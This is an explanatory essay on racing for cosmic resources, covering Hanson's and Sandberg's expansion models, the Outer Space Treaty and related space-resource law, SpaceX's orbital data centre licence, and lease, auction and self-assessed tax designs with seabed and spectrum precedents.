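The economist Robin Hanson asked what happens if the race never stops. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he models a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. He calls the places where they can settle oases and the probes they send out seeds. He makes these assumptions:

- A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and sends out more seeds.
- Nobody enforces property in empty oases, so each one goes to the first seed to land.
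- Colonies choose for themselves, and they differ in what they want.
- The wave has been spreading long enough for differences in speed to matter more than what the first colonists intended.

Let x be the distance that a seed travels and T the time from one landing to the next. A colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches for one seed to survive the trip, so each colony has N/A successors. Suppose that a colony launches a million seeds and that one in a thousand survives. It then has 1,000 successors, far more than it needs to replace itself. Some other colony will launch sooner, or send its seeds further, and accept more deaths in return. Its descendants pull ahead and reach the empty oases first. The trade keeps paying until each colony has just one surviving successor, so the colonists at the front are the ones who make

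x/T as large as possible, subject to N/A ≥ 1.

Of the million seeds, 999,999 now perish. Colonies will also use almost any amount of resources to make tougher seeds. In Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far.

The colonists' original values hardly affect this result, because those who stop to build something lasting fall behind. Even the stragglers mostly inherit the priorities of those at the frontier, so they hurry after them. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Much of the starlight and stellar gas might survive because nobody could turn it into new seeds fast enough.

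The loss is smaller than the title of Hanson's paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggests, because a slower group could later use the resources that the first wave of colonists ignored. Hanson lists these later waves among the things he didn't model properly. He also leaves out new technology and agreements between colonies. In a later article, Hanson (2008) says the outcome will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

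Unlike Haddock's farmers, his colonists also don't leave home too early. With a constant risk of losing seeds along the way, they do best to wait until growth at home has begun to slow.

### What extra speed costs

Hanson's result needs many generations of colonies, because selection has to work on each in turn. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that sends probes directly to distant galaxies, so that there are few generations and less time for the frontier to change anyone's values. If a fraction f of the available mass goes into the probes, and perfect engines turn the rest into energy to launch them, their speed is

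v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. The table applies his formula to a journey of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Fuel per kilogram of probe | Speed as a share of light speed | Journey time in millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.866 | 1,155 |
| 9 kg | 0.995 | 1,005 |
| 99 kg | 0.99995 | 1,000.05 |
| 999 kg | 0.9999995 | 1,000.0005 |

The first increase in fuel shortens the trip by 150 million years, the next by 5 million, and the last by only about 50,000. Someone with no rivals would never burn 900 extra kilograms of fuel to reach a galaxy 50,000 years sooner when she could use it for billions of years. But if the first to arrive gets the whole galaxy, racers would burn the extra fuel to get there before their rivals.

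Physical limits may stop them. A probe moving near light speed runs into thin gas, which strikes it like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a speed only slightly above the second row's, while a needle a metre long could almost reach the third row's speed. Once everyone is at the limit, more fuel doesn't help. The racers might then send extra probes in the hope that a rival's will fail, which could consume any amount of material. Otherwise Sandberg expects little waste, because expanding at the highest feasible speed would take only a very small part of the resources within reach. He also expects the party with the most resources to win, since it can match every probe its rivals send and make each one faster, so a clear leader would take everything, as in the race for the asteroid.

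Launching first may not help, because a later, faster probe could arrive sooner. Sandberg calculates that a launch to a galaxy a billion light years away is worth delaying by a year if the delay would make the probe just one part in a billion faster. This gives rivals for distant targets a reason to wait until their technology stops improving, but it does much less to slow a race for the asteroids.

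Racers also can't use resources they don't yet control. A company in Haddock's world could borrow against the future value of its claim, but a racer in the solar system can't borrow energy from another galaxy. If all the probes left from here, the race could use up the solar system's resources and still waste only a tiny part of what lies within reach, though the loss would still matter greatly to the people living here. The race could waste a large share of the universe only if it started again at each new star or galaxy, as it does in Hanson's model.

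Nobody knows how much energy and matter faster probes would need. The requirements for braking alone vary widely. At 87% of light speed, a probe with a perfect engine needs to weigh only 3.7 times as much as the payload it has to stop. With a fusion engine of the kind Sandberg considers, his formula gives a factor of about 64,000. Some probes could brake against magnetic fields or let the expansion of space slow them down, which would change these figures. The amount of coarse dust between the stars is also uncertain, and so is how quickly anyone could harvest most of a star's energy to launch more probes. Because of this last uncertainty, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear".

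### Locusts

If everyone loses from a race, everyone has a reason to agree to slow down. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, even with an AI that only wants paperclips, because burning a galaxy for a little extra speed would leave that AI with less metal. He is more worried about what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values would burn a galaxy without regret to reach the next one 1% faster, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to prevent that waste.

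One reply is that a civilisation with better aims could copy the locusts for a while. It could expand just as fast and start using its galaxies for something worthwhile only when there was nowhere left to race to. The instructions would add almost nothing to a probe's weight, and because the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, a tiny difference in speed would never have time to build up into a large lead. But the civilisation would need to keep its purpose intact for billions of years, and it would have to burn many early galaxies just as the locusts did. Carlsmith also lists things the civilisation might refuse to copy, such as lying or creating suffering.

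Another reply is that space may be defence-dominant, meaning that a place is much easier to hold than to conquer. In Friedman's example, settlers on an asteroid have plenty of rock to hide behind or throw, whereas a ship trying to land has none. Sandberg adds that a defender able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy everything before an invader got any of it. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely alone might lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about kinds of war that have never been fought.

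The reader's estimate also seems too low, even if the 80% is right, because it assumes that locusts do no damage when defence is easy. Defence dominance protects galaxies that already have an owner, but it doesn't slow the race for unclaimed ones. It probably intensifies that race, since whoever arrives first can expect to keep what they take. Forethought therefore counts wasteful expansion as a danger even in a defence-dominant universe, and suggests that every probe carry rules against racing.

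The loss would then depend on how many galaxies the locusts reached first. If they reached a tenth, they could burn that tenth, and defence dominance would make it very hard for anyone to stop them. Keeping locusts from getting started would avoid this, but Carlsmith points out that it might require a frightening amount of control over what everyone else may build. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such control.

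## What existing law allows in orbit, on the Moon and beyond

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, so a company that sent machines to an asteroid would already have rules to follow. The diplomats who wrote the treaty were worried about nuclear weapons and rival claims to territory on the Moon. They included nothing about mining or computing, so lawyers have to work out from a few short articles what a company may own and whom it may keep out.

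### Free use without territory

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, printed in the UN space office's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, leaves all states free to explore and use outer space "on a basis of equality". It also guarantees free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies. It calls exploration and use "the province of all mankind", but that phrase doesn't clearly make humanity the owner of anything, because it describes activities and not the celestial bodies themselves.

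Article II bans "national appropriation" of any part of space, including by use or occupation. A country that ran a base on the Moon for a century would still not own the ground beneath it. Together, Articles I and II come close to the left-libertarian view that anyone may use natural resources but nobody may own them.

Article II mentions only national appropriation, so it is less clear whether companies may claim territory. Dennis Hope, an American, has sold plots on the Moon since 1980 on the theory that private people may claim what states may not. The main obstacle to this theory is Article VI, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. The state must authorise and continually supervise them, and ensure that they comply with the treaty. An article in The Space Review, an online magazine, concludes that companies can't appropriate anything their governments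 can't.

Private title to land in space would also need a court to uphold it. A country whose courts ordered foreigners off a lunar crater would be exercising authority over territory, which is what Article II was meant to prevent. This argument works even if Article VI doesn't extend Article II's ban to companies.

The law treats equipment much more generously. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and whoever owned it on Earth still owns it in space. The same applies to objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body". But the article only preserves existing ownership, which becomes important when machines start building other machines from local metal.

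Owning a lunar base would give a company less power to exclude people than owning a factory on Earth. Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, representatives of other countries may visit any installation on a celestial body if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. This rule doesn't cover satellites in orbit. Article IV forbids military bases and fortifications on celestial bodies, so a government couldn't lawfully garrison a crater to protect its miners. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests, and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. If a company parked its solar collectors in front of someone else's, its government would probably be in breach of Article IX, but the treaty provides no court to decide such disputes.

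Any country may leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice. A year was short in 1967, when a space programme took most of a decade. If factories in space could double in number every month, a country that had one when it gave notice would have about 4,000 by the time the treaty no longer barred it from claiming territory. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which would bind even countries that leave, but a government willing to leave the treaty to claim territory might ignore customary law too.

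### Taking material without owning the ground

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention ore that someone has dug up. People who think a company can own it usually compare mining with fishing, since a fisherman owns his catch even though no country owns the high seas. Their opponents reply that digging up a resource and selling it is the appropriation "by means of use" that the treaty forbids.

History gives the permissive side some support. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, Soviet probes brought back about 300 grams, and no government seriously disputed that each country owned what it had collected. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny fragments from the Soviet samples for $442,500. But the two countries collected these small amounts for science, and governments that tolerated this did not thereby agree to industrial mining.

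The United States took the permissive side in 2015. Under the US Code, Americans engaged in commercial recovery, including companies, may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any space resource they obtain. Congress added that the country was not claiming sovereignty over or ownership of any celestial body.

The right begins only when a company has obtained the material. Landing on a deposit or surveying it doesn't give the company ownership, so if two companies reach the same vein of metal, each owns what it digs out. This is the same rule of capture that makes oil companies pump too fast. A company that left half of an asteroid for later would have no title to that half.

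The Act also covers only material obtained in accordance with US international obligations. If the treaty does forbid extraction, the Act gives miners no rights to what they extract, so Congress can't have settled the dispute by passing it. Another article in The Space Review criticizes the Act for leaving it unclear whether people can own certain resources. Starlight could be one of them, because the Act defines a space resource as a non-living resource in its natural place in outer space, including water and minerals, and it is hard to tell whether light leaving the solar system fits.

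Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law whose first article allows space resources to be owned. A company needs a minister's permission before its mission and must have its registered office in Luxembourg, but its shareholders can live anywhere. The law does not cover orbital positions or radio frequencies. The United Arab Emirates passed a law on space resources in 2019, and Japan passed one in 2021.

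None of these countries can impose duties on the rest of the world. An American court could stop one American company from taking another's ore, but a Chinese company in the asteroid belt has no duty to obey American law. This is roughly what Stilz's Kantian theory of property would predict.

The Artemis Accords are meant to get many governments to accept the same reading. The United States and seven other countries signed them in 2020 as political commitments that are not legally binding. Membership passed 75 in September 2026 (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Vietnam became the 78th signatory a month later (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Neither China nor Russia joined in the first five years.

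The signatories agree that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves open that some extraction might. They also agree to use safety zones. An operator announces where it is working and what could go wrong, and others coordinate with it before entering. A zone should be no larger than the operation needs, change as the work changes, and end when the work does.

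A safety zone gives its operator no right to turn people away, and the signatories promise to respect free access. In practice, a zone could still keep rivals out. If the only good ice in a crater lies under one company's drills, rivals can't mine it without breaching their duty to avoid interfering with the drills. A fleet of machines that kept copying itself would also operate indefinitely, and its zone would keep growing.

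For modest amounts of material, the permissive reading seems right. Article I guarantees the use of space, and a right to use metal would be worth little to a builder if anyone else could then take it. The reading is much weaker for a whole asteroid. Unlike fishing, which leaves the sea in place, taking apart an asteroid leaves nothing for others to access freely.

### The common heritage of mankind

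The Moon Agreement of 1979 closes most of these gaps. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", so common ownership covers the resources themselves as well as their use. No state, company or person may own any part of the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place". The same rules apply to the rest of the solar system, except Earth.

The words "in place" suggest that someone could own a resource after removing it. The Agreement lets states collect scientific samples and use local material to support their missions. For commercial mining, they promise to set up an international regime when it "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's purposes would be to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploring the Moon. (Deep-sea mining already has an international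 authority of this kind.)

Fewer than 20 countries belong to the Moon Agreement. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024, so the Agreement can't restrain the countries most likely to mine. Australia was able to join the Agreement and also sign the Artemis Accords because the Agreement leaves so much to a regime that nobody has set up.

A working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to find principles that both camps can accept. In March 2025 it received the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). UNOOSA's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* followed in October and separates the parts on which members broadly agree from proposals that individual members have added.

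Those additions still include the principle at the center of the dispute, that extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission from an advocacy group with observer status, discusses this proposed principle, which is worded almost exactly as it is in the Accords. Members had not reached a common understanding on it.

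In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, reported that it would go through the text in order, starting with the preamble and definitions. According to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a transcript of the meeting, he promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six further meetings from 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027. Consensus means that any one member can hold up the result. A draft preamble published by UNOOSA includes a sentence, still in brackets because it is disputed, stating that the principles would create no legally binding rights or obligations. If the group agrees that extraction is lawful, the main effect will be to make it harder for governments to argue otherwise.

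### Who gets an orbit

Governments have had much more practice at allocating orbits. Most communications satellites used to go to geostationary orbit, a ring 35,786 kilometres above the equator where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same spot on the ground. Satellites too close together on this ring interfere with each other's signals if they use the same frequencies, which limits how many the ring can hold.

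The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of who uses which frequencies from which orbits. An operator asks its government to file a plan, and later filers must coordinate with earlier ones. The operator normally has seven years to start using the frequencies, or the claim lapses. For large constellations, it must also have 10% of the satellites in place within two years of that deadline, half within five years and all within seven.

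This is a first-possession rule with a deadline. The operator gets a right of use, protected against interference for as long as it keeps using the frequencies, but never owns the orbit. The deadlines exist because a filing costs very little compared with a satellite. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. After other countries protested, it settled for six and then offered to rent them out.

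Countries without rockets saw early on that such a system would favour those that had them. In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other countries on the equator issued the Bogotá Declaration, in which they claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. They also argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation didn't apply, because no treaty defined where outer space began. Under their claim, anyone who wanted to put a satellite in those parts of the orbit would need their permission. They considered the parts above the oceans the common heritage of mankind.

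The argument from gravity would apply to every orbit around the Earth, including those that cross every country, since all of them depend on gravity. Other governments rejected the claim and satellite operators continued to ignore it, although Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country. The declaration's signatories had a better argument about fairness. They pointed out that if only rich countries can reach an orbit and the first to arrive keeps its place, the rich countries have divided the orbit among themselves, even if none of them claims to own it.

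The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union describes orbits and frequencies as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access. For certain frequency bands, governments have reserved geostationary positions for every country, including those with no satellites. For other bands and orbits, the first to file still has priority.

### Data centres in orbit

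In 2026 companies began seeking permission to put AI compute into orbit on a very large scale. Most of them want sun-synchronous orbits, which keep roughly the same angle to the Sun all year. The best of these orbits follow the line between day and night, where solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. Shi and Christensen (2026) listed the plans in *To ODC or not to ODC* for the Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable. The table shows the seven largest plans and their status after the first American decision.

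| Project | Satellites planned | Altitude in km | American licence for the constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | 1,000,000 | 500–1,002 | Granted 25 November 2026 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 | Applied, not yet granted |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 51,600 | 500–1,800 | Applied, not yet granted |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede | 20,000 | 700–1,000 | Applied, not yet granted |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (China) | 2,800 | 500–1,000 | Not needed |
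| Google and Planet, Project Suncatcher | 81 | about 650 | Not yet granted |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology (China) | 16 | 700–800 | Not needed |

Google's figure comes from a design study, and Starcloud had launched only one demonstration satellite by May 2026. If every plan in the table went ahead, SpaceX would own 86% of the satellites.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American satellites because they use radio. SpaceX applied to it in January 2026 and described its plan as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all of its star's energy, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It would be a very small step. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the size of each satellite as 70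 to 75 metres. Suppose, much too generously, that each one were a solid square of solar panel 75 metres on a side. Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so a million of them would intercept

10⁶ × 75² × 1,361 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹² watts.

That is about one part in 26,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and one part in 50 trillion of what the Sun puts out.

SpaceX had asked for altitudes up to 2,000 kilometres and for exemption from the usual deadlines. The FCC approved altitudes only up to 1,002 kilometres and still set deadlines. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These deadlines match the ITU's timetable, and they let SpaceX reserve places for all one million satellites until 2035 by deploying only one.

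The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergencies, can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. The licence lasts 15 years from the first working satellite. If that satellite started working in 2028, the licence would expire in 2043, three years after the deadline for the last satellite.

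On paper, SpaceX has received a temporary and rather weak use right. SpaceX (2026) told objectors that it "seeks no exclusive use of any spectrum or orbital resources". But a satellite excludes others from the place it occupies even if its owner has no exclusive right to it. A flat ring around the Earth between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up has an area of about 22 million square kilometres. If SpaceX spread its million satellites evenly over one such ring, the nearest neighbours would be about five kilometres apart, a distance each satellite covers in less than a second. SpaceX plans to use several orbits, so the real spacing would be wider, but later operators would still have to fit their satellites around those already there.

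Hardly anyone is responsible for rationing room in orbit. Shi and Christensen warn that the ITU and the FCC both concentrate on radio interference and may not deal adequately with physical crowding. The ITU's rules apply only up to 3,000 gigahertz, and lasers operate at far higher frequencies, so a data centre that communicated entirely by laser could take up an orbit without an ITU allocation.

Smith reports that the FCC also treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society objected that no other licensing agency can take its concerns into account. Old satellites are also a problem for latecomers. Shi and Christensen give the example of a rule that operators dispose of 99% of their satellites, which would still leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit out of a million. If each of the million had a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision,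 there would be about a thousand collisions.

The applicants have pressed the FCC to move quickly. But Shi and Christensen point out that in the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX warned investors that the technology is unproven and may not be commercially viable. Both positions make sense if early applicants get priority, because a company then has reason to apply for an orbit well before it knows whether it can use one. That incentive can start a race to file applications.

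### An AI company on an asteroid

Suppose an American AI company lands 100 tonnes of mining robots on an unclaimed asteroid about 450 metres across, with a mass of 100 million tonnes. The robots dig out metal and use it to build solar collectors, computers and more robots. The table compares the company's position under American law with its position if its home country were a party to the Moon Agreement.

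| | Under the 2015 Act | Under the Moon Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Robots sent from Earth | Owns them | Owns them |
| The asteroid before mining | Does not own it | Does not own it |
| Metal it has dug out | Owns it, if the treaty allows extraction | May own it, subject to an international regime that doesn't exist yet |
| Computers made from that metal | Owns them on the same condition | As for the metal |
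| The ground its base stands on | May use it | May use only what the base needs |
| Sunlight reaching its collectors | May use it | May use it |
| The rest of the asteroid | Must let others in, but may ask them to coordinate | Must not impede their access |

At first, the difference between owning the metal and owning the ground protects everyone else quite well. A rival could land on the other side of the asteroid and start digging, and the company could object only if the newcomer endangered its machines. But if the machines double their total mass every year, they will weigh about 100,000 tonnes after ten years, or 0.1% of the asteroid's mass. After 20 years they will have used up the whole asteroid, and the company will own all of its material without ever having owned the asteroid itself.

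Someone might stop this by arguing that consuming a whole celestial body is appropriation, even if digging a mine on it isn't. But the treaty doesn't define a celestial body, and some lawyers doubt that a rock small enough to move counts as one. It would also be hard to decide when the company had to stop, because there is no agreed percentage and the company could leave a small amount behind to avoid consuming the whole body.

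By then, only one-millionth of the machinery would have come from Earth. Article VIII gives the United States jurisdiction over objects launched into space that are on its registry, and Article VII makes a state that launches an object liable for the damage the object does. A robot built on an asteroid by another robot built there was never launched. The United States would still have to supervise the company under Article VI, but it isn't clear that any state would have to pay if one of the later robots wrecked a foreign spacecraft.

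It isn't clear which American agency would supervise the mine. The FCC would license its radios. In March 2026 the Commerce Department proposed a voluntary certification process for new kinds of space activity, but Shi and Christensen note that the House of Representatives had not advanced any bill to give it or another agency authority over such activity. The company could also move to one of the dozens of countries outside the Outer Space Treaty, but it would still need a rocket, and most countries that launch rockets have joined the treaty.

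The company would face fewer restrictions if it sent the robots to another star, because the Moon Agreement and its promise to share the benefits apply only within the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation would still nominally apply, since the treaty has no outer boundary and so covers every galaxy.

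## Leases, auctions and taxes on commonly owned resources

The governments that joined the Moon Agreement promised to set up an international regime for mining but never settled how it would work. The usual model is an authority that acts for all the owners. It gives companies the right to use parts of the resource, charges them rent, and spends the money on public purposes or pays it out to individuals. Similarly, when a town owns a market hall, the stallholders run their own businesses and keep their profits, and their fees help pay for public services.

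Silk (2024) argues in *Should Space Belong to Everyone?* that common ownership of space would give governments less need for weapons, since they would have no territory there to defend. But Silk thinks such a system would be hard to enforce. Even with good enforcement, an authority that charged too little would let companies keep the rent and compete wastefully for contracts, while one that charged too much would stop anyone from building anything.

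### Henry George's tax on land

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George blamed the private ownership of land for the persistence of poverty in cities that were growing rich. A woman might buy an empty plot at the edge of a town, leave it unused, and find twenty years later that a new railway station next door has made it worth ten times as much. On George's view, she hasn't earned the increase, because she made neither the land nor the station, but a neighbour who built a house has earned the value the house adds. George wanted governments to tax away the rent of land and abolish taxes on buildings, wages and trade. Owners could still sell their land or leave it to their children, but they would no longer profit from just holding it.

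A tax on houses leads people to build fewer houses, but a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. Starlight is like land in this respect, as long as the authority taxes only the rent. Suppose a company's collectors around one star sell power worth 100 a year, and building and running them costs 60 a year, including an ordinary return for investors. The rent is the remaining 40, and the company would still build if the authority took all of it. If the authority instead took 40% of sales, a company at a second star with the same sales but costs of 70 would lose 10 a year. It therefore wouldn't build there, although the star could have produced a rent of 30.

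George's argument fits a star better than it fits most land, because nobody has improved the star. Generations of farmers have drained and cleared the fields on Earth, so assessors have to guess how much of a field's value is natural. But George also relied partly on the fact that the surrounding community creates much of a plot's value, and a galaxy a billion light years away has no surrounding community. The case for giving its rent to everyone on Earth therefore has to rest on the disputed view that nature belongs to everyone.

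Matter is harder to tax than light because users consume it. An annual land tax works because the land is still there the next year. Once a company has turned an asteroid into computers, the authority must either charge once for the metal or keep charging for as long as the company holds it. George's rule also gives prospectors no reason to look for a platinum deposit, because the tax would take the deposit's whole value.

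### Three ways to charge for one asteroid

The asteroid in the earlier example costs 100 to claim and at first yields 2 a year. The yield grows at 3% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. A secure owner would wait 30.5 years and make a profit worth 33 in year 0, while racers would go at once and make no profit. An authority can stop the race by deciding who may go. How it charges then determines when work starts and who gets the profit.

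Under a lease, the authority lets one company use the asteroid and takes a royalty, a fixed share s of the yield. The company still pays the whole cost, so it waits until its own share of the yield covers the interest:

(1 − s)R = rC.

With a royalty of 20%, the yield has to reach 6.25 instead of 5, which takes 38 years. Higher royalties cause longer delays, and the authority's income peaks at a royalty of 60%.

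In an auction, companies bid a single payment for the right to use the asteroid permanently. If several have the same costs, they bid the price up to 33. The winner then starts in year 30.5, because nothing it does later changes the amount it paid.

*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) proposes a self-assessed tax. The holder of a resource names a price for it, pays a percentage of that price every year, and must sell to anyone who offers it. At a tax rate of 7%, machines that cost 100 would cost her 5 a year in interest and 7 in tax, so she would wait to invest in them until they yielded 12 a year.

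| Design | Year work starts | Authority gets | Company keeps | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Lease, 20% royalty | 38 | 9 | 22 | 1 |
| Lease, 60% royalty | 61 | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| Auction among equals | 30.5 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 7% self-assessed tax on asteroid and machines | 60 | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| 7% self-assessed tax on the asteroid alone | 30.5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The amounts are values in year 0, and some rows don't add up to 33 because of rounding. The last two rows compare Posner and Weyl's tax with George's. *Radical Markets* (Posner and Weyl 2018) extends George's idea from land to all property, including machines, and taxing machines delays the work by about 30 years. The last row assumes that a buyer pays separately for the machines, at cost, so the tax falls only on what nobody made.

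The auction looks ideal here only because everyone knows the numbers. A real company might pay 33 for an asteroid that turned out to be worthless, so cautious bidders would offer less. With a royalty, the owners share that risk, because a company that finds nothing pays nothing. But if a lease is so cheap that the winner keeps 22, each applicant has reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to get it. Leases also expire, and a company whose lease is about to end will dig out whatever it can and stop making repairs.

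### Selling the airwaves

Governments have tested auctions thoroughly on radio frequencies. For decades the FCC gave broadcasting licences away after hearings about which applicant would serve the public best. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling them, and when he put this to the FCC, one commissioner asked whether it was all a joke. Defenders of the hearings usually argued that frequencies were too scarce to leave to the market. Coase replied that land is scarce too, and that stations interfered with each other because nobody had properly defined their rights.

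Coase also argued that if rights are clear and trading them is cheap, a frequency will end up with whoever will pay most for it, no matter who gets it first. Suppose a frequency is worth 10 to one station and 15 to another. If the government gives it to the first station, the second will buy it for between 10 and 15. If the government auctions it, the second station wins with a bid just over 10. The same station broadcasts either way, but only the auction brings in money for the public. The United States awarded some licences by lottery before the FCC began holding auctions in 1994. In 1989 one group won the mobile phone licence for Cape Cod in a lottery and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

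Coase's result holds only if the parties can bargain easily. Two broadcasters in the same city can agree on a price in an afternoon, but neighbours ten light years apart would wait 20 years for a reply to each offer, so a bad initial division of resources would take much longer to correct. Governments haven't applied his idea consistently even to nearby space. Since 2000 Congress has barred the FCC from auctioning orbits for international satellite services, and SpaceX got permission for its million satellites without bidding against anyone.

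Auctions also need competing bidders. When New Zealand auctioned radio licences in 1990, winners paid the second-highest bid, so one firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. In November 2026 the US government auctioned two 20-year leases for deep-sea mining in its own waters near American Samoa. Two companies took part but only one placed bids, and it won both leases at the minimum price of $3 million each (Wieffering 2026, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa in first sale*). The leases cover 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), so the company paid about 19 cents an acre.

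Even that sale may not stand. According to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026), a federal court halted the mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life. An auction for a star that only one company could reach would also end at the minimum price the authority had set.

### Naming a price and having to sell at it

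Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, designed their tax to stop owners of radio spectrum, land and companies from holding out for excessive prices. Posner's short explanation of the same name uses a house as an example. An owner wouldn't value the house at one cent to avoid the tax, because someone would buy it at that price.

If a collector swarm is worth 1,000 to its holder and the rate is 7%, she pays 70 a year by naming her true value. Naming 500 would save her 35 a year but let anyone take the swarm for half of what it is worth to her. Naming 2,000 would cost her an extra 70 a year and put off buyers. She does best to name exactly 1,000 if there is a 7% chance each year that someone else would pay more than that. If the chance is higher, she gains by naming more and holding out for a better price, and if it is lower, she gains by naming less. If only one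 company could operate around a star, it could therefore name a price close to zero and pay almost nothing.

A tax rate high enough to make owners state honest prices would also discourage them from investing, and Posner and Weyl think the best compromise for most assets is 5 to 10% a year. Rallo (2018), in *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge*, objects that the tax penalises the work of finding out what an asset is worth. This would be a serious problem for prospectors. A company that surveyed its asteroid and found platinum would have to raise its price and pay more tax, or risk losing the asteroid to someone who had learned of the discovery.

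The tax would also heavily penalize saving. If a holder handed over 7% of her fuel each year, she would have less than half of it left after ten years, so she could never keep a star's gas until the universe is colder. With an auction, she could wait as long as she liked.

Fennell, in *Property Attachments*, observes that the scheme would put everyone's belongings permanently up for sale. *Radical Markets*, the Cato Institute's hostile review of the book, calls the forced sale of homes "horrific". The objection is weaker for asteroids, because a mining company can take its money and start again elsewhere. But if people one day live as software, the collectors that power their computers will matter to them at least as much as a house does now, and a richer neighbour could buy those collectors at any time. Exempting whatever keeps people alive would answer this objection, though every company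 would then want its machines to qualify for the exemption.

### Common ownership on the seabed

The main large-scale trial of common ownership has taken place on the deep seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, the seabed beyond national waters and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any of it, and members must share the financial benefits fairly. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, runs the system. It had 172 members in March 2026, according to its annual report (2026).

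To explore, a company needs a sponsoring member state and a contract with the Authority. For the metal-rich nodules that interest miners most, an applicant may have to offer two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority then reserves one of them for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining arm. Contractors also have to give back part of their areas as they explore. In July 2026, a German agency gave up 75% of one area, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). A similar rule for asteroids would stop companies from holding large claims after doing little work.

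Members of the International Seabed Authority haven't agreed on what mining contractors will pay, but the draft rules combine a royalty with a charge on profits. *An equalization measure for deep-seabed mining in the Area* (Wilde, 2026) gives an example in which a mine pays the Authority $3.7 billion in royalties over its life and pays its sponsoring state $2.6 billion in tax. To stop sponsors from attracting companies by waiving this tax, delegates agreed in 2025 that a contractor should owe the Authority 25% of its profits, minus whatever it pays its sponsor. A company would then gain nothing from choosing a tax haven, because the Authority would collect the tax that the haven waived. An authority for space would need a similar rule, since an AI company could register in whichever country taxed it least.

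The Authority has so far approved exploration but no mining, so it has no mining revenue to share. Contractors' fees cover about 18% of its $26.4 million budget for 2025 and 2026, and members pay most of the rest. The fund that might distribute profits exists only as a concept note. Contractors have, however, surveyed parts of the seabed and trained people from developing countries.

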